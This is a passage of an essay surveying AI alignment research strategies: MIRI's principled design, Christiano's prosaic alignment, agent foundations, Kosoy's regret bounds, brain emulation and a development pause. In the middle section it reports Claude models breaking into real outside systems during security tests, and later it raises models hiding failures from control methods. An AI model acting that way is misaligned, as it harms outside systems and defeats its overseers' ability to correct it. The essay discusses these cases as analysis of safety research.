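MIRI's side wanted to find simple procedures behind the kinds of thinking that confuse people. The minimax rule for games is an example. Suppose a chess program has two possible moves. After the first, a careless opponent would leave the program five points ahead, but a good one would leave it nine points behind. After the second, the program is at least one point ahead whatever the opponent does. Minimax picks the second move because its worst outcome is better. A person could have reasoned the same way, so people can explain the program's choice as they would explain their own.

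Training a network doesn't produce this kind of explanation. If someone trains a network to guess whether mathematical statements are true, it may guess well, but the trainer still won't know how sure a reasoner should be of an unproved statement. The puzzle remains, and it is harder to see inside the network. MIRI's researchers thought that people who left such puzzles unsolved would have no good reason to believe their AI was aligned.

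Christiano wanted a method that could turn any capable AI into an equally capable aligned one. Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI by themselves, and if aligned systems are much weaker, companies will use unaligned ones. If a network is capable because training adjusts its weights to raise a score, Christiano would look for an aligned system that works for the same reason, or for proof that none can exist. He expected most technical problems to have either a solution or a clear reason why they have none. Finding such a reason would also help, because it would show what people had to give up and might persuade companies to coordinate.

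Christiano's approach relies on people checking a small sample of an AI's decisions very carefully. An AI that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a reviewer who spends a day on each decision checks one in 86,400. With a hundred reviewers, a fault that affects one decision in a thousand turns up about once every ten days, and further training can correct it. But if one decision in ten million is disastrous, the AI will make one about every four months, and the reviewers will find one about every 270 years. Christiano proposed that reviewers could use AI systems they already trusted to check far more decisions, but this works only if the first of those systems is trustworthy.

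Taylor found both sides somewhat persuasive. She thought theorists might find good rules of reasoning that are too slow to use, and Christiano's methods might then train a fast system to follow them. If his approach failed, she expected it would be because aligning every possible AI is much harder than finding one good one. Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected aligned AI to take more resources to design, maintain and secure, because human values are complicated. He doubted anyone would find one clear reason why alignment was impossible, and thought it more likely that there would be many small difficulties and that the people who ignored them would finish first.

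### How the two approaches have fared

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a history of the alignment field, says that events have borne out Christiano's prediction about what kind of AI companies would build. Christiano expected "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo points out that prosaic AGI was also a research strategy, which could fail even though the prediction was right. In the second part of the history, Ngo dates the field's move towards practical, experimental work to around the time of OpenAI's founding.

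Some researchers think the strategy is working. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumed no further progress on alignment. The article argues against this optimism, which had become more common among researchers.

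Evidence from the following months was less favorable to the optimists. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Ngo thinks it is bizarre to say after such incidents that technical safety work has gone surprisingly well. Still, the damage was limited, and people found out what had happened. The incidents show that current methods are unreliable, but not that nobody could make them reliable.

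Ngo also complains that a small group of researchers who said they were pursuing prosaic alignment did a great deal to make AI more capable, including by helping to scale up language models and develop ChatGPT. If he is right, their work left less time for every other strategy.

The search for principled AGI has produced no system that competes with trained networks. Its successor, a field called agent foundations, looks for a mathematical account of agents, meaning things that pursue goals. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says the work is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and it is hard to see how experiments would help. He compares it to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before general-purpose computers.

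An anonymous comment under Altair's essay objected that for every mathematical model that captures a messy part of the world, a great many similar models don't, and that researchers can tell them apart only by experiment. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that researchers could test a theory of agents on people and on today's AI models. Altair replied that he intends to make testable predictions but, after more than three years, has no theory ready to test. Other commenters defended this kind of work by pointing to Einstein's thought experiments and to information theory.

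A theory can reasonably begin without experiments, but without them nobody can tell whether the work is going well, which is a serious drawback for anyone working to a deadline. Someone who joined the field very early commented on Ngo's history that the field has little connection to the AIs companies are developing now and is "only" an extremely enjoyable kind of mathematics. Principled design would look much more promising if someone used a theory to build even a modest general system that people could explain and that performed nearly as well as a trained network of similar cost. Christiano's approach would look more promising if methods that align one generation of models kept working on the next without major repairs while outsiders tried to break them.

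### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

Whether to look for a theory at all depends on what sort of theory is possible, a question Richard Ngo raised in his September 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, whether the object is a car, a planet or a tennis ball. But nobody can write down a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits. A white coat hides a hare in snow but exposes it on a brown hillside, so the equation would have to describe the whole animal and everything around it.

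Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is like momentum, in that a simple theory can describe it precisely. People who believe this tend to think that there is an ideal way to make decisions and that AGI will very likely be an agent. Ngo was sceptical because the intelligence of animals, people and neural networks all looked messy to him. If he was right, a theory of perfect reasoners might explain little about the AGI that people build.

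*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related division in AI research. On its account, realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people can measure in any system, while pluralists think there are many capacities, which depend on context and don't reduce to one measure. But a pluralist could believe that each capacity has its own precise theory, and so be a realist in the other sense.

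Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with Ngo about fitness, pointing out that biologists have mathematical models of evolution even though no equation describes a particular bird. She expected intelligence to be similar, with a fairly simple general theory and very complicated individual minds. Ngo answered that safety researchers want to build better birds. A general theory of evolution might include the claim that species evolve faster when there are predators. The equivalent for AI would be that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, which is true but doesn't help anyone make a machine safe.

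Kosoy replied with the example of cars. Cars are complicated, but their designers still rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics, partly because trial and error is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose one journey in a million ends in an explosion. Testers who make 10,000 journeys have about a 1% chance of seeing one, but if the public makes 100 million journeys a day, about 100 cars would explode every day. Language models have the same problem, since companies can test only a tiny fraction of what users will ask.

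Her other example was cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory. Today cryptographers can show that breaking many different systems would require solving one of a few mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most of those problems might turn out to be easier than they look, but researchers can concentrate on a few assumptions instead of thousands of separate designs. Kosoy hoped for the same in AI safety. But people design codes to make such proofs possible, and nobody designs trained networks that way.

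Another participant in the debate compared AGI to aircraft. A full explanation of how a bird works would be very complicated, but engineers with a useful theory of flight can build machines that fly faster and carry more than birds, and these machines can be simpler and more reliable. So even if human intelligence is a mess, AGI needn't be. This is a good reason not to infer too much from the brain, but AI developers have not taken the opportunity to design something simpler, since training a language model is more like breeding a stronger bird than designing an aeroplane.

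### Whether safety needs more theory than capability does

Abram Demski, who has worked on agent foundations, thought that Ngo's question mattered less than it seemed. He accepted that rationality is more like fitness than like momentum, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution to make sense of the similarities between animals, and he wanted a comparable theory for agents. He thought developers might be able to increase capabilities "blindly", with a lot of computing power and enough tricks, but would need a better understanding to align powerful systems with much confidence.

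Demski argues that confidence doesn't require an accurate model of everything. Someone protecting a computer network can't predict exactly what attackers will do, so they look for an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 99% likely, all five hold about 95% of the time. If it needs a hundred, they all hold only about 37% of the time. A safety case that depends on a long list of claims about what a neural network's features do has the same weakness as the argument with a hundred assumptions.

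The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that an imprecise theory would be much use. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to behave almost exactly as the one above it requires. Shah thought people could build this way on theories with very precise predictions, as satellite navigation builds on relativity, but not on something as loose as an estimate of an animal's fitness. To find out how antidepressants work, he would study what happens when an animal takes one rather than what makes animals fit in general.

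*Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, separates Shah's doubts from Ngo's. Ngo doubted that a precise theory of rationality existed, while Shah thought that having one might not help anyone align an AGI built some other way. The success of opaque systems strengthens Shah's objection, because a theory of how to build agents from scratch now has to be useful for systems that nobody built from it. Demski believed it would be, at least roughly, and the disagreement is unresolved.

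Demski's claim that capability may come without understanding has held up very well. His other claim, that safety needs understanding, is harder to test because most systems so far have been too weak to do much harm even if they were badly aligned.

Ngo has since changed his mind. He wrote under Altair's essay that he now endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised, and in his 2026 history he calls agent foundations the only part of alignment research that he would reliably promote. He values it because scientific theories sometimes hold far beyond the cases that inspired them, whereas the long-term effects of engineering work are hard to predict, not because the theory has started to produce results. A reply in the comments on his history adds that a subject people don't understand always looks messy, as motion did before Newton. That is a fair reason not to give up early,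 but subjects that really are messy look that way too.

One difficulty for Ngo's new position is that a theory of intelligence would probably also help people build more capable AI. Several commenters raised this, and Demski had said the same earlier. Ngo thinks that the theory helps alignment more than capability, but accepts that he has not yet explained why.

If intelligence is like momentum, researchers should eventually find a few quantities that predict how well a person, a chess program and a language model will do on unfamiliar tasks. If it is like fitness, they will keep needing a new explanation for each kind of system. Current research on how language models work internally looks more like the second case, though chemistry might have looked that way too before the periodic table.

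### Guarantees without a complete explanation

Kosoy's own programme tries to prove that a learning system will do well without describing everything inside it. The main tool is a regret bound. Regret is the gap between the score a learner gets and the score it would have got by acting as well as possible from the start. A regret bound is a proved limit on that gap, for example:

regret after T steps ≤ 10√T, so at most 1,000 points after 10,000 steps (0.1 a step), and at most 10,000 points after 1,000,000 steps (0.01 a step).

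The learner may go on making mistakes for ever, but they cost it less and less on average.

A simple example shows how someone can prove a limit on a learner's mistakes. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules for predicting whether a shop will be open, and one of them is always right. Each day the learner follows the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. As in Solomonoff induction, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can be wrong at most nine times, because a tenth mistake would leave less than one rule. The proof works for any such set of rules, so nobody has to read them or know which one is correct.

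A guarantee like this would suit an opaque system, since people could rely on it without interpreting a trillion weights. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a good theory would tell people how much data an AI needs to learn something. For example, the makers of an AI that is supposed to learn what people value have to know whether it can do so in a reasonable time. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether results will carry over to larger systems or different algorithms.

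Several of the assumptions behind such proofs fail in the real world. One is that mistakes can be undone. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons, one of which gives it a point per step for ever and the other nothing for ever, and it has no clue which is which. If it picks the wrong one, it loses a point on every step, so its average loss never shrinks. No learner can do better than chance here. Kosoy calls such a situation a trap. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about permanent mistakes, and an AI that damaged civilisation could not start again.

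Kosoy proposes letting the AI hand decisions to a person. At each step the AI either acts or lets its human adviser act, and both choose from the same set of actions. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement, assuming that the adviser never falls into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI learns which actions are safe by watching the adviser, and asks for help less often over time. The assumption about the adviser is quite demanding, because people do fall into traps, and they have no experience of many of the choices a superhuman system would face.

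Passwords cause a different problem. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it types the right string of 30 zeros and ones. This world is simple to describe, and the agent can start again after each attempt, but there are more than a billion possible strings. So even in a simple world without traps, nobody can guarantee that an agent will learn quickly. Kosoy regards this as a fault in the way theorists usually state guarantees, since nobody would call an agent stupid for failing to guess a password.

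The shop example also assumed that one of the 1,000 rules was correct. A real machine cannot have a complete and correct model of a world that contains people, other AIs and the machine itself. If none of the rules is correct, the learner may reject them all. Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed a theory in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one rule might be that the shop is always closed on Sundays, with no prediction for other days. That rule can be true even though the shopkeeper's habits are too complicated for the learner to model.

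A guarantee about a score ensures safety only if the score captures safety. In one of Kosoy's proposals for this problem, a person working on a task keeps reporting how likely she thinks she is to succeed without more help. The AI learns which actions later raise her estimate, and takes those when it can. This avoids defining a good outcome in advance, but the AI is only as safe as the person's judgement of her own progress.

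A sound proof can also fail in practice if its assumptions don't hold. Kosoy gives the example of a provably secure system whose user chooses their birthday as a password.

Today's networks are the hardest test for the programme. Kosoy believes that any genuine learning method, including the deep learning behind current AI, must satisfy some regret bound, and that theorists haven't found the right one yet. If so, the theory could eventually apply to systems that engineers built without it. The known guarantees for practical algorithms assume worlds far simpler than ours, usually without traps, so they don't yet apply to systems like Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The best evidence for the programme would be a bound that correctly predicted, before a large network was trained, how it would behave on tasks unlike those in its training. If the theory still applied only to toy worlds in ten years, that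 would count against it.

### Emulating people first

Someone who doubts that people will understand AGI in time might prefer to copy a mind they already trust. An emulation of a decent person would start with human values, so nobody would have to define those values or train a machine to have them. It could work on alignment much faster than ordinary researchers, or improve its own intelligence and help prevent others from building dangerous AI. This is risky too, because the emulated person would be extremely powerful and cut off from normal human life. But supporters think it is better than building an AGI whose goals nobody understands.

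The main objection to brain emulation is that the harm starts partway through the project, before almost all of the benefit arrives. Researchers will learn to copy useful parts of the brain before they can copy a whole person, and AI developers can use those parts. Suppose an emulation project has a 5% chance of finishing and a 60% chance of stalling after it has published useful partial results. If finishing counts as a gain of 100 points, the project is worthwhile only if the partial results do less than about 8 points of harm (0.05 × 100 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3).

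Opponents say the history of AI safety research is a reason to worry. Researchers who worked publicly on the ingredients of AGI sped up its development, while those who avoided the subject made little progress. A secret project that continued until it had built a human emulation would avoid leaking its research, but it would have to be very large and stay secret for many years.

Machine learning could fill some gaps in what researchers know about brain cells, but it would make a copy of a person's brain less trustworthy. A network trained to replace a missing mechanism will probably find something that works, but it may not be what the brain does. The copy might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then drift away as its artificial parts kept learning in their own way. The parts copied from the person would then no longer be a good reason to trust the whole machine.

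Not all research on brain emulation carries the same risk. A map of which cells connect to which reveals little about how the brain learns, so some opponents of emulation do not object to such maps. Opponents also grant that if another group had already worked out the brain's most powerful algorithms but had not yet built a dangerous AI, it might be worth racing to finish an emulation, because the algorithms would already be known.

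The objection has weakened in one respect since trained networks took the lead. Developers built these networks without a theory of the brain, so partial results from emulation would probably speed up their work less than opponents fear. But the success of trained networks also makes it much less likely that emulation will come first, because companies that don't need a brain scan have no reason to wait for one. The strategy now requires somebody to hold back other kinds of AI for decades. Its supporters could point to progress if researchers emulated a small animal's brain and the emulation learned from experience as the living animal does, without training to fill gaps in the researchers' knowledge.

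### Stopping until there is a science

Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superhuman AI. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they say their warning does not depend on whether people can understand intelligence, because a machine that nobody could ever understand might still kill everyone. Whether people can understand intelligence does matter for what they should do after they stop.

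If people could never understand intelligence, they would have to either ban AGI permanently or accept the risk of building it without understanding it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can understand intelligence but are nowhere near doing so, so they recommend pausing development until there is a mature science of intelligence, then using that science to solve alignment. ChatGPT might remain a puzzle after decades of study, but they take this as a reason not to scale up that kind of system to superintelligence, rather than as a sign that every intelligent system must be equally hard to understand.

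Engineering often comes before science, and some critics doubt that anyone could develop a science of intelligence without building more systems to study. People ran steam engines for over a century before there was a theory of thermodynamics, and the engines gave scientists something to measure. But science also helped engineering, as another commenter on Ngo's retrospective pointed out. James Watt's major improvement to the engine drew on Joseph Black's research into heat.

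For AI, the objection matters less than it seems to. A ban on training more powerful systems would leave thousands of existing ones to study, and researchers are a long way from explaining even those. Studying existing systems might not reveal the behavior of much stronger ones, which is why Kosoy wants a theory as well as experiments. More time would also help with discoveries that have to come one after another, which adding researchers doesn't speed up much.

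The harder problem is making a ban last. Suppose ten organisations could break it, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in any year. The ban then has about an 82% chance of surviving one year but only about a 13% chance of surviving ten. Science on the scale Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind could take much longer than ten years. So a ban would have to make cheating difficult, for example by controlling the chips that large training runs need, instead of relying on everyone's good intentions.

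Ngo thinks a pause could be extremely good, but that governments could easily carry it out very badly, and that almost nobody is thinking clearly about the difference. He would rather work first on justified trust between the AI companies, and between the United States and China. Trust and a ban probably depend on each other, since neither country is likely to accept a ban if it expects the other to cheat.

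Opaque systems in wide use make a stop harder to agree on, because people rely on them and companies earn a great deal from improving them. A ban could let people keep using current models, which would reduce the loss, but they would still give up whatever better models might do for medicine or science. Compared with the danger avoided, that loss is large if Dalrymple's 5–8% risk estimate is right, and larger if the true risk is lower still. It is small if the risk is anywhere near his earlier estimate and a stop would remove most of it.

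The case for stopping would be stronger if methods that controlled weaker models kept failing on more capable ones, especially if those models learned to hide the failures. It would also be stronger if researchers could show that more time would let them understand the models, perhaps by fully explaining one small language model that could hold a conversation. If they worked on such a model for ten years and got little further than they are now, a pause to understand larger ones would look more like a permanent ban.
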